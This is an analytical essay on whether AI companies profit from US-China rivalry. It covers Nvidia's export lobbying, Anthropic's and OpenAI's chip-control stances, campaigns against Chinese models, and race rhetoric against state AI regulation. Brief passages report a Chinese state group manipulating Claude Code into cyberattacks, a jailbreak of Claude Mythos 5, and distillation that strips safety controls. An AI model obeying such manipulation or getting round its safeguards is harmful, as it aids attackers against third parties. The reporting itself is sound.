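The First World War is the standard objection to the idea that commerce prevents conflict, because governments went to war even though their economies depended closely on each other. Engelsberg Ideas' *Did globalisation cause the First World War?* describes some of these ties. Berlin relied on British coal almost as much as on coal from Silesia, and six German factories in Russia produced 80 percent of the country's chemicals.

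Gartzke and Lupu reply that the fighting started where economic ties were weakest. In 1906 Austria-Hungary stopped importing Serbian livestock, in a dispute known as the Pig War. Serbia found other buyers, and trade between the two countries fell so far that it was unlikely to restrain either of them in 1914. The more closely connected powers of Western Europe had gone through several severe crises without fighting. France and Germany disagreed about territory and colonies, yet German money financed iron mines in northeastern France.

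In their account, alliances then drew the connected powers into a war that began elsewhere. Germany had refused to give Austria-Hungary its full support during the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, which helped keep those wars from spreading. Afterwards, German leaders felt they could not let their ally down again. Russia, which had backed away from supporting Serbia, faced a similar choice. Both powers tied their policy to allies with less to lose economically.

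The historian Joachim Remak, whom Gartzke and Lupu quote, wrote that businessmen in 1914 were "among the strongest advocates of peace". This supports the claim that trade gives businesses a reason to want peace, but it weakens any hope that such businesses can prevent a war, because they failed to prevent that one. Gartzke and Lupu also point out that economic ties made governments overconfident. Both sides knew how much a war would cost and had seen the other back down before, so each expected its opponent to give way first.

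Mulligan (2026) argues in *The Fraying Bonds of Peace* that economic ties helped keep the great powers at peace for four decades and later helped push them towards war. Britain and France could use loans, trade treaties and investment to get what they wanted. Germany was more vulnerable to financial pressure, while Italy, Austria-Hungary and Russia could not protect their vital interests by economic means. From 1911 these four countries turned to military force to make up for their weakness. During a standoff over Morocco that year, French investors withdrew money from Germany, which had to back down. According to Engelsberg Ideas, Germany expanded its army partly in response.

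Mulligan disagrees with Gartzke and Lupu about whether economic ties themselves became a source of danger. The Moroccan episode supports Mulligan, since financial pressure ended one crisis and contributed to the military build-up before the next. According to a review in H-Diplo/ISSF, the political scientist Dale Copeland makes a related argument that leaders worry about future access to vital markets and can enter conflicts to secure it. On either view, a company's sales abroad promote peace only while the customer's government trusts that the supply will continue.

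Researchers also disagree about how much businesses and states lose when war breaks out. *Commerce and Conflict* (Gowa and Hicks, 2015) found that countries replaced much of their lost trade during the First World War by trading with other partners, and that the cost of adjusting was small compared with the war's other costs. The *International Security* article *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* adds that states often have good reason to keep trading with an enemy, particularly when their economies are closely connected. It concludes that economic ties could not prevent a conflict between the United States and China from escalating.

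These findings are compatible with the heavy losses that Glick and Taylor measured, because trade between enemies can collapse while each country buys more from somewhere else. Buying elsewhere protects the country better than it protects its former supplier. If a government replaces a foreign AI model with a domestic one, its offices keep working, but the foreign developer loses the contract. Developers may therefore fear a conflict much more than their governments do.

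### Investors who profit from rivalry

Tension between states can affect a company's owners differently from the company itself. Phenomenal World's *Defense Dividends* (2026) argues that private investors now profit from rivalry between states and also feed it. Venture capital deals in defence technology rose from $27 billion in 2024 to $50 billion in 2025, and asset managers' holdings in the global arms industry have nearly tripled in value over the past decade. *Defense Dividends* contends that a stable international order increasingly conflicts with the returns these investors need.

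Some asset managers own shares in companies on opposing sides. BlackRock, the world's largest, holds about 6 to 7 percent of Airbus and Rheinmetall and is a major shareholder in Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. A committee of the US House of Representatives found in 2024 that BlackRock and Vanguard had each provided about $1.9 billion to Chinese military companies blacklisted by the US government.

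These figures show that investors gain from rearmament, but they are weak evidence that large asset managers want it. BlackRock manages more than $10 trillion, and $1.9 billion is less than 0.02 percent of that. Most of its money is in civilian companies that would lose heavily in a war between the United States and China. Many of its funds also track an index, so they buy whatever shares the index contains. The exposure formula would almost certainly give a negative result for a major war if it were applied to everything BlackRock owns.

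Phenomenal World's argument is stronger for venture capital funds that specialise in defence. A fund that owns only drone makers and battlefield software companies has the same exposure as a traditional arms maker and also needs its companies to grow quickly. However, the surge in deals followed the wars and rising military budgets of recent years, so the figures do not show how much investors contributed to the demand they now profit from.

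The article's most important claim for AI developers is that military subsidies and government support protect them against weak profits, and that a government might use national security to justify rescuing them after a crash. The first part is less convincing than it was in 2025 because Anthropic's revenue has grown rapidly. But a rescue could be worth far more than the 2.8 percent that the invented developer loses from tension. A developer with large fixed costs therefore has a reason to persuade its government that the country must not let it fail, and a foreign rival makes that case easier to make.

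## What AI companies want from foreign markets

The second premise, that AI developers want customers in many countries, is true of the leading American companies, but they do little or no business in China. Anthropic, for example, made about a third of its 2025 revenue abroad while refusing to serve Chinese-owned companies. Such a developer has almost no Chinese sales to lose if US-China relations get worse.

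Companies can have three aims in foreign markets. A company that wants to sell to its home country's rival has a direct stake in good relations, because worse relations threaten its sales. Nvidia, for example, lobbied hard to sell to China. A company that wants to sell to third countries, such as Germany or Brazil, may gain or lose customers there when the United States and China quarrel. A company that wants to keep the rival country's products out of a market gains from the quarrel, because governments become more willing to ban those products. OpenAI and Anthropic have looked for customers in third countries and supported limits on their Chinese competitors.

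### Nvidia's campaign to sell to China

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and its Chinese sales kept growing for two more years. The annual figures in the table come from *Segment Information*, a note in Nvidia's accounts. The quarterly figure for China covers only the data-centre chips Nvidia sold there under US licences, so it is not fully comparable with the others.

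| Period | Revenue from Chinese customers | Total revenue | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |
| Quarter to October 2026 | $2.4 billion (licensed chips only) | $115.8 billion | 2% |

The decline began in April 2025, when the US government started requiring a licence for the H20, the chip Nvidia was then making for China. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the rule and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and materials it no longer needed. Without the rule, the H20 would have brought in about 15 percent of the quarter's revenue.

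In October 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that its market share in China had fallen from 95 percent to zero. According to Quartz's *Nvidia has been basically wiped out in China*, he added that Nvidia's forecasts assumed no Chinese sales and that any would be "a bonus". Yet Nvidia reported $19.7 billion in revenue from Chinese customers for that financial year, partly because some of the H20 sales came before the April rule. Nvidia's accounting method may also have raised the figure. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) explains that Nvidia now assigns revenue to the country where the customer has its headquarters. If a Chinese company bought chips for a data centre in Malaysia, they would count as Chinese revenue.

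Huang spent months lobbying to get back into the Chinese market, and the US government partly gave way. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that President Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, after a summit with President Xi Jinping in 2025. In January 2026 the government began considering export applications one by one. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, on condition that the chips passed through the United States, where a 25 percent tariff applied.

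Nvidia had a large potential market in China and used its influence to loosen a restriction on trade between China and the United States, as the argument that AI companies differ from arms makers predicts. The Nye Committee had found nothing comparable among munitions companies. But Huang argued for trade in terms of American advantage rather than better relations, even though his company had the most to gain from selling to China. He told an interviewer in April 2026 that conceding China would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In an interview reported in Tech Newsday's *Nvidia says its China AI chip market share has dropped to zero* (2026), he said that giving up such a large market probably did not make "a lot of strategic sense".

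Nvidia's success in Washington did not give it the Chinese market, because Beijing wanted to depend less on American technology and restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Chinese approval, and several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each.

On November 17 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China and had no plans to resume. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason. The Chinese import limits may explain the decision, but Nvidia's position had also changed in the previous week. The US government had issued a new rule on Chinese access to chips abroad, and Huang, who had led the campaign, had resigned amid allegations about his personal relationships, including one with an alleged Chinese spy. The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang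 resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026) describes him as the AI industry's "biggest champion".

Nvidia's board then set up a permanent committee on national security and export controls. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, acknowledged that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) quotes a Beijing analyst who warned that the committee might lead Nvidia to restrict itself more than the law required. If it did, the company would have less reason to argue for trade with China than it had under Huang.

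Nvidia can also do well without China. The company reported that its revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was 103 percent higher than a year earlier, though licensed chips for China made up only 2 percent of it. If China's share of revenue had been the same as two years before, Chinese customers would have spent about $22 billion that quarter, which explains the lobbying. But as long as customers elsewhere will buy nearly every chip Nvidia can make, losing China does not threaten the company, so it has less stake in good relations than the size of the Chinese market suggests.

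### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has taken the opposite position from Nvidia on chip controls. When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI policy in early 2025, Anthropic urged it to tighten the controls and close loopholes, according to American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*. That December, its head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, testified to a Senate subcommittee in a statement titled *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025). In May 2026, while Trump was in China for a summit, Anthropic published another call for stricter controls.

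The two companies' positions fit their commercial interests, since chip controls make Nvidia lose customers but hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The controls may also help Anthropic get the enormous numbers of chips it needs, because a chip that goes to Alibaba is not available to the cloud companies that supply Anthropic.

But Anthropic has also given up revenue. In September 2025 it barred companies majority-owned by Chinese entities from using its services, even if they operate outside China. It says this cost it several hundred million dollars, a substantial sum before its revenue grew sharply in 2026. The motive could still be purely commercial, since distance from China could make the company more attractive to American government agencies and banks. Still, the ban is evidence that Anthropic's position on China doesn't simply follow its short-term profits.

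Anthropic's legal form gives it another possible motive. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Managers who believe that a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous could therefore support chip controls even if shareholders lost money. Outsiders cannot easily tell that belief from self-interest, because both are reasons to support chip controls.

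OpenAI, which also does not offer its services in China, has put more emphasis on third countries. In its 2025 advice to the administration, it proposed "exporting democratic AI", which meant spreading American AI among allies while restricting access for adversaries, above all China. It wanted to keep a system that sorted countries into tiers, but change it to encourage them to adopt AI in line with democratic values.

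Under such a policy, rivalry with China gives allied governments that fear Chinese influence a security reason to buy an American model such as OpenAI's, and gives Washington a reason to help sell it. OpenAI still wants peaceful customers for a civilian product, but it would gain if the world split into two camps and most rich countries ended up in the American one.

Tension between great powers can also reduce an American developer's sales in third countries. A government that sees those powers use AI against each other may decide to depend on neither and pay for a domestic model instead. The American developer would then lose the customer to a local competitor. The overall effect on its sales depends on whether these governments worry more about China or about the United States cutting them off.

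OpenAI does not always speak of China as an adversary. In the week of the May 2026 summit, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested a global system for governing AI that could include China, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. OpenAI had no Chinese sales to protect, so a direct stake in the Chinese market cannot explain the suggestion. It could reflect real concern about the technology, or a hope that one set of international rules would be easier to comply with than many national ones, and OpenAI had little to lose by making it.

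Google, which sells much more than AI models, asked for milder controls than Anthropic did. Google and the US Chamber of Commerce wanted rules that protected national security without hampering American businesses abroad. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, warned that overly strict controls might hurt American competitiveness more than they hurt adversaries. So the AI industry as a whole did not push for a harder line on China in 2025.

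### Campaigns against Chinese models

Chinese developers compete with OpenAI and Anthropic mainly through cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A bank that uses one does not pay OpenAI or Anthropic for each question it asks. By May 2026 a US Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, only about eight months behind the best American ones. That summer China's Moonshot AI released another strong model, Kimi K3.

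American efforts to restrict these models began in early 2025, when Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek's app from government devices, partly because it sent users' data to servers in China. That March, OpenAI went further in its advice to the administration, calling DeepSeek "state-controlled" and suggesting that the United States and its closest allies ban Chinese models that threatened privacy or security.

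In the summer of 2026 executives at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that cheaper Chinese models threatened both the market and national security. The White House vowed to ban Chinese open-source AI, according to *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. The White House then backed away from a ban. In early August officials met American technology companies to settle a voluntary system of safety testing, which exempted Chinese open-weight models. Many American companies had reportedly opposed tighter restrictions on open-weight models, arguing that such restrictions would give China the lead in that part of the industry.

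The retreat shows how divided American companies are over Chinese models. A developer that charges for access to its own models gains if customers cannot use a free Chinese one. A cloud provider can rent out the computers that run the Chinese model, and a start-up can build a product on it, so both would lose from a ban. In this case, the companies that wanted access to Chinese technology seem to have had at least as much influence as those that wanted to keep it out.

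American developers also complain that Chinese companies copy their models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. This costs much less than developing the same abilities independently. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic based the accusation on its own records, which outsiders cannot check.

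China Daily replies that Washington is hypocritical, because American companies are free to distil Chinese models. But Chinese developers publish their open-weight models so that others can build on them, while Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude's answers to train a competitor. The reply does somewhat weaken the claim that Chinese models are too dangerous to use, since American companies evidently want to use them.

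Developers answer the charge of self-interest by pointing to security. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, summarises what Anthropic told investors about China in its prospectus. The company warned that a copy of Claude made by distillation could have its abilities without its safety controls. It also said that in September 2025 a Chinese state-supported group manipulated Claude Code, the company's programming tool, into attacking about 30 targets around the world, and that a few of the attacks succeeded.

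That operation is a good reason to keep Chinese state hackers away from Claude. It is a weaker reason to bar every Chinese-owned company, because hackers can hide who they are and Anthropic admits that third parties have got around its controls. It does not support a ban on Chinese models, because the attackers did not need them.

Joe Grogan, who advised President Trump on domestic policy from 2019 to 2020, accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of protectionism in the Washington Examiner article *Big AI subsidizes the Left — then begs Trump for protection* (2026). He accepts that China is a serious challenge but says the companies are turning "patriotic language into a protection racket". In his view, they present a business problem as a national emergency so that the government can solve it for them. The American chemical industry made a similar appeal in its old campaign for tariffs.

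The security argument is more convincing for some restrictions than for others. A ban on DeepSeek's app in government offices stops officials from sending data to China and hardly affects OpenAI's sales. But when an American company runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, the data can stay there. The government would need another reason to ban that use, such as evidence that the model had hidden flaws or slanted its answers in Beijing's favour. Such a ban would also remove a cheap competitor from a large part of the market, which strengthens the charge of protectionism. That charge is harder to make against chip controls, which have cost Nvidia, one of America's most valuable companies, billions of dollars.

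A ban on Chinese models would bring American developers the same commercial benefit whether or not the security concern is sincere. If many American customers were using those models, a ban might raise a developer's domestic sales by about 4 percent, which is what the hypothetical developer needed to offset its loss from international tension.

### When Washington overrules the companies

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls this "unprecedented". The order cut off Anthropic's foreign customers for those models and also covered foreigners inside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that it extended to Anthropic's own employees who were not citizens. To make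 sure it complied, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The order followed Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, wrote that the report had reportedly made the White House worry about Chinese access to Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that rival models could find the same information without a jailbreak. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that dozens of security executives signed a letter supporting the view that finding such information was a normal ability for any model that writes secure code.

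The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic announced that it would start restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison 2026). The models had been unavailable for more than two weeks. Anthropic had no Chinese-owned customers to lose, but fear of China had still interrupted its sales to everyone else. This is the best evidence that tension between states puts a developer's peaceful foreign sales at risk. But Anthropic and the administration had been in a dispute over military uses of Claude since early in the year, and the government might have treated another developer more gently.

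The effects could also outlast the order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, tells AI developers to consider whether they need controls to check their users' nationality. A foreign customer that suddenly loses access to a model has reason to look for a supplier at home. Roytburg notes, however, that Europe has no real alternative to the American models, so European customers may resent their dependence for years before they can do much about it.

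Anthropic had itself argued that AI was so important to national security that the government should control exports of the chips it depends on. Officials who accept that argument may apply it to AI models too. A developer that calls its product a strategic asset therefore takes a commercial risk, and may have some reason to be careful with such language. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that similar restrictions could return, last longer or cover more of its models.

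Five months later the government turned to chips in data centres outside China. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power in countries such as Malaysia without importing chips. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' combined speed. About 760 of Nvidia's H200s would reach it, a small fraction of the chips in a large modern data centre.

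Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold had 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because someone might divert them to China. Qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from that requirement.

The rule affects each kind of AI company differently. Nvidia could sell fewer chips to overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. American cloud providers lose Chinese customers, but they gain an advantage in the five countries over local competitors, which now need a licence for the same chips. American AI developers gain if their Chinese competitors have less computing power to train and run models.

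The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export office, normally writes such rules, but its announcement attributes the text of this one to the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

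Companies sometimes win these arguments. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and put new controls on some AI models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Nvidia's lobbying for the H200 also succeeded for a time. But the June order and the November rule show that a government worried about China will override its companies' wish to sell abroad, including in countries with which it has no dispute.

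### Dependence on chips from Taiwan

An AI developer with no customers in China still has a strong reason to fear a war over Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The most advanced AI chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan. The Taiwanese company TSMC, for example, makes Nvidia's H200. Anthropic's prospectus warns that a military conflict, a blockade or economic pressure in the Taiwan Strait could severely disrupt the supply of advanced chips for years.

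During such a disruption, a developer could keep operating at first with the chips already in its data centres. But it would stop growing, because no company can keep adding customers as fast as Anthropic has without new chips. Investors who had paid for further growth would probably lose much of their money. Nvidia would be in a worse position, since it would have few new chips to sell. It also earned about 20 percent of its revenue in the year to January 2026 from customers headquartered in Taiwan.

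For a traditional arms maker, wartime orders could make up for a disruption to its supplies. A war over Taiwan could also bring an AI developer some extra military work, but probably far too little to replace the growth it would lose from such a disruption.

A developer that fears a war would shut down Taiwan's chip factories has much less reason to oppose smaller steps, such as a ban on Chinese models or a new chip control, because these steps leave the factories running.

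Chip controls may reduce what China would lose in a war over Taiwan. A country that relies on Taiwanese factories for its best chips has a reason not to endanger them. If American controls keep those chips out of China and Beijing restricts imports to help its own chip makers, Chinese developers will come to depend on factories at home. A halt in Taiwanese production would then hurt American developers much more than Chinese ones. No one knows how much this would matter to Beijing, whose claim to Taiwan is far older than the AI industry. But by supporting chip controls, a developer could put its own supply from Taiwan at greater risk.

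AI developers' own dependence on Taiwan could also shrink. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, and the US government wants more of the industry to move to the United States. Each new American factory would make a blockade of Taiwan less harmful to AI developers, which would weaken their main commercial reason to fear one.

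## Race rhetoric as an argument against regulation at home

The third premise, that companies use race rhetoric mainly to avoid regulation at home, fits much of what OpenAI, Google and Meta have asked of the US government, and it fits the industry's election spending even better. It does not fit Anthropic, which has used the same rhetoric to ask for some rules. It also does not account for how often companies cite the race with China when they want electricity, public money or government contracts.

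### Five requests behind the same warning

A warning that China may overtake the United States in AI does not tell a government what to do about it. The speaker has to add a request, and the request shows who would benefit if the government acted on the warning. Speakers have used race rhetoric to ask for:

- less regulation, such as a federal law that overrides state AI laws
- subsidy and energy, such as tax credits for data centres or faster permits for power lines
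- protection from competitors, such as a ban on Chinese models
- military orders, such as a contract to build a model for an intelligence agency
- tighter safeguards, such as government tests of powerful models

Only the request for military orders closely matches the merchants-of-death thesis. One speech can contain several of the categories, and the categories can overlap. For example, if the government lets developers train models on copyrighted books without paying, it frees them from a legal constraint and also gives them something valuable at the authors' expense.

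The audience and timing of a company's warning about a rival country can also suggest its purpose. A company that wants weapons orders has reason to talk to defence officials and the committees that write the military budget, while one that wants to stop a state law will talk to state legislators, or to members of Congress who could override them. If a warning comes out just before a vote on a bill, it probably has something to do with the bill, especially if the company wanted the same outcome before the threat appeared.

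These clues cannot prove a motive. An executive who does not care about China and one who is terrified of it might both ask Congress to override state AI laws, the first because rules cost money and the second because rules might let China catch up. Both would go to the same committee in the same week, because that is when the committee decides.

Evidence helps distinguish fear of China from commercial interest only if it is more likely under one motive than the other. A company's request for a policy that would cost it money is informative, because an executive who did not care about China would have little reason to make it. The absence of such requests can also be informative. If a company warns that China must not get ahead but opposes every measure that would limit its own sales, fear of China is probably not its only motive. Even then, motives may differ within the company. The chief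 executive may believe the warning while the lobbyists use it because it works.

### The submissions of March 2025

In February 2025 the White House asked the public for advice on an AI Action Plan. It said it wanted to strengthen America's position as an "AI powerhouse" and prevent "unnecessarily burdensome requirements", according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. NITRD, the federal programme for information technology research, published 10,068 responses.

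Every company that replied knew that its reader wanted to beat China and disliked regulation, so the race language is weak evidence of motive. Just Security compared the submissions of companies, think tanks and campaign groups, and found concern about China's progress in nearly all of them. The requests varied much more than the language. Even the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group that wanted stronger limits on the government's own use of AI, warned of losing ground to foreign adversaries.

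OpenAI (2025) warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Its first proposal was to shield companies from state rules on the security of the most advanced models if they joined a voluntary partnership with the federal government. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and argued that they helped China, because a state can enforce its laws more easily against an American company than a Chinese one. The enforcement problem is real, but the count exaggerates the burden, since most bills never become law.

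OpenAI also wanted the government to defend AI training as fair use, the legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. It wrote that if Chinese developers had unlimited data and American ones lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Platformer, whose author disclosed that his boyfriend worked at Anthropic, found it absurd to suggest that America would lose at once if its companies had to pay for data.

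Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) described a "global AI competition" and likewise asked for a federal law to override state laws on advanced models. Google did not want developers held responsible when customers misused their models. It accepted federal regulation of particular uses of AI where the need was clear, whereas OpenAI offered only a voluntary scheme. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, notes that OpenAI had loudly called for AI legislation a year or two earlier.

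Meta, which publishes its Llama models for others to download, mainly asked the government not to restrict such models. It told the White House that they were essential to "win the AI race against China" and that export controls would let Chinese companies set the world's standard. Platformer notes that researchers had already used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. Meta did not mention this, though a company motivated only by fear of China probably would have. But Meta's argument has some merit, because developers who cannot get an American open model may well choose a Chinese one.

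Anthropic (2025) praised the aim of strengthening American "dominance" and then asked for more government involvement. It wanted federal agencies to be able to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic, for risks such as help with biological weapons. It wrote that the government should require developers like Anthropic to run such tests if the evidence showed critical risks to national security. Platformer compares this approach to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter, because Anthropic presented AI safety to a sceptical administration as national security.

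The table lists each company's main requests. For Meta, it lists those reported by Platformer and PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*.

| Request | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less regulation | Override state laws for companies in a voluntary scheme; protect fair use | Override state laws on advanced models; protect fair use; no liability for customers' misuse | No limits on open models; declare AI training fair use by executive order | Fewer procedural barriers to AI in federal agencies |
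| Subsidy and energy | Tax credits, loans and purchase guarantees; special economic zones; faster permits | Faster permits; research funding; help with the risk of energy investments | None reported | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027; faster permits |
| Protection from competitors | Bans on Chinese equipment and some Chinese models; chip controls | Action against foreign barriers to American AI; lighter chip controls | None reported | Tighter chip controls; export limits on some models |
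| Military and other government orders | Paid projects for security agencies; faster approval of AI tools | Simpler purchasing, including for defence and intelligence | Federal use of open models, including for national security | Faster military and intelligence purchasing; AI throughout government |
| Tighter safeguards | Voluntary testing | Shared standards for identifying security risks | None reported | Government testing, possibly mandatory; stronger security at AI companies |

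Most of these requests concerned business at home, as the premise predicts. Two of OpenAI's five proposals were about escaping legal constraints, and Google and Meta also emphasized such constraints. But all four companies also wanted the government as a customer. OpenAI asked it to fund custom models, trained on classified data, for tasks with no commercial market, such as geospatial intelligence. These models would be much like a traditional arms maker's products, because only security agencies would buy them. Three months later, OpenAI signed its contract with the Defense Department.

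The request for military work was still a small part of OpenAI's 15-page submission. It came at the end, after the proposals on state laws, exports, copyright and infrastructure. A company that mainly wanted military orders would probably have put that request first.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and the submissions followed in March. According to Platformer, OpenAI and Meta cited DeepSeek in support of policies they had sought before anyone had heard of the company. DeepSeek therefore cannot have been the original reason for those requests, though it may have made the executives more worried about them.

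### Older uses of the same argument

American technology companies were using China as an argument against regulation well before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. In 2018 a photographer captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". The following year Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second most senior executive, made the similar point that nobody was going to break up Chinese companies.

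The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, collected these examples in 2023 and found the same argument in fights over competition law, privacy and public funding. In 2021 a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued in a paper that four competition bills threatened national security. A group of former senior security officials then sent a similarly worded letter. Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

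The companies kept making the same request but citing a new threat, which suggests that they often started with the policy they wanted and looked for an argument afterwards. Their argument about China also left out China's own regulation. AI Now points out that Beijing was tightening its data protection rules and enforcing competition law against Alibaba and Tencent.

According to AI Now's 2025 account, AI companies had mostly used race rhetoric to resist regulation since the mid-2010s. From about 2023, the Biden and Trump administrations began to treat AI as a strategic asset and offered support for data centres, government purchases and export controls against Chinese rivals. AI Now calls this the "AI arms race 2.0". In the exposure formula, the companies used to gain mainly through *r*, the regulation costs they avoided, and could now also gain through *a*, state aid.

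AI Now's account explains why companies kept using race rhetoric after Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI safety. In Axios' *Inside the AI race*, a sponsored interview from late 2025, Meta's policy chief Joel Kaplan said "This is a real race" and praised the administration for removing obstacles to investment in energy and data. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) told the White House that keeping the lead in AI depended on the country's chips, data, talent and energy. If race rhetoric had been only a defence against federal rules, companies should have needed it less once the White House was on their side.

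But AI Now's account also shows that companies in the industry have different interests in the race. Export controls closed much of the Chinese market to Nvidia, and the cloud company Oracle objected to them too. Success in persuading Washington that AI was a strategic asset cost these companies a lot of money.

### The attempt to stop states from regulating AI

The clearest use of race rhetoric against regulation came in May 2025. On May 8 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas chaired a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He had said beforehand that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the senators that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Two weeks later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years.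 Supporters warned that America would lose the race to China without the ban (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

Companies reasonably complained that a developer selling in every state may have to meet dozens of different requirements, and that a single national law would be simpler. But the House bill contained no national safety law to replace the state ones. Fear of China could justify a strict national standard just as well as no standard. The bill's supporters chose the version that would have left developers with the fewest obligations, which is good evidence that their purpose was less regulation.

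On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Many of the senators who voted to remove it also wanted to beat China, but they wanted states to be able to protect children, artists and consumers. The rhetoric's power is therefore limited, since politicians can accept that there is a race and still reject what a company asks for to help win it.

President Trump took up the cause again in November 2025, arguing that China would catch up if American companies had to follow fifty sets of state rules. In a December executive order, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. The order can discourage states from passing new laws, but it cannot cancel existing ones. OpenAI had acknowledged in its March submission that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress.

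### Leading the Future and Build American AI

In August 2025, less than two months after the Senate vote, a group of technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with $100 million. Super PACs are political funds that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network's backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (Fortune, 2025).

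The network's choice of targets is better evidence of its purpose than that promise is. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes its aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. The network's most prominent target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who wrote a bill to regulate AI and then ran for Congress.

Leading the Future and its rival Public First spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises the figures Sledge tracked for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of that, or 42 percent, for or against Bores, who lost in June. A single House seat has little effect on military budgets or China policy, so his bill is the best explanation for the money spent against him.

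The network's advertisements did not always mention what its backers wanted. Before the Texas primary in March 2026, its affiliate American Mission promoted the Republican candidate Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". The group's main concern was domestic law, but The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that its advertisement said Gober supported investment in technology to "defeat China" and never explicitly mentioned AI.

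Leading the Future also has a nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, which pays for policy advertisements. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported in October that the group was preparing a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal rather than state regulation.

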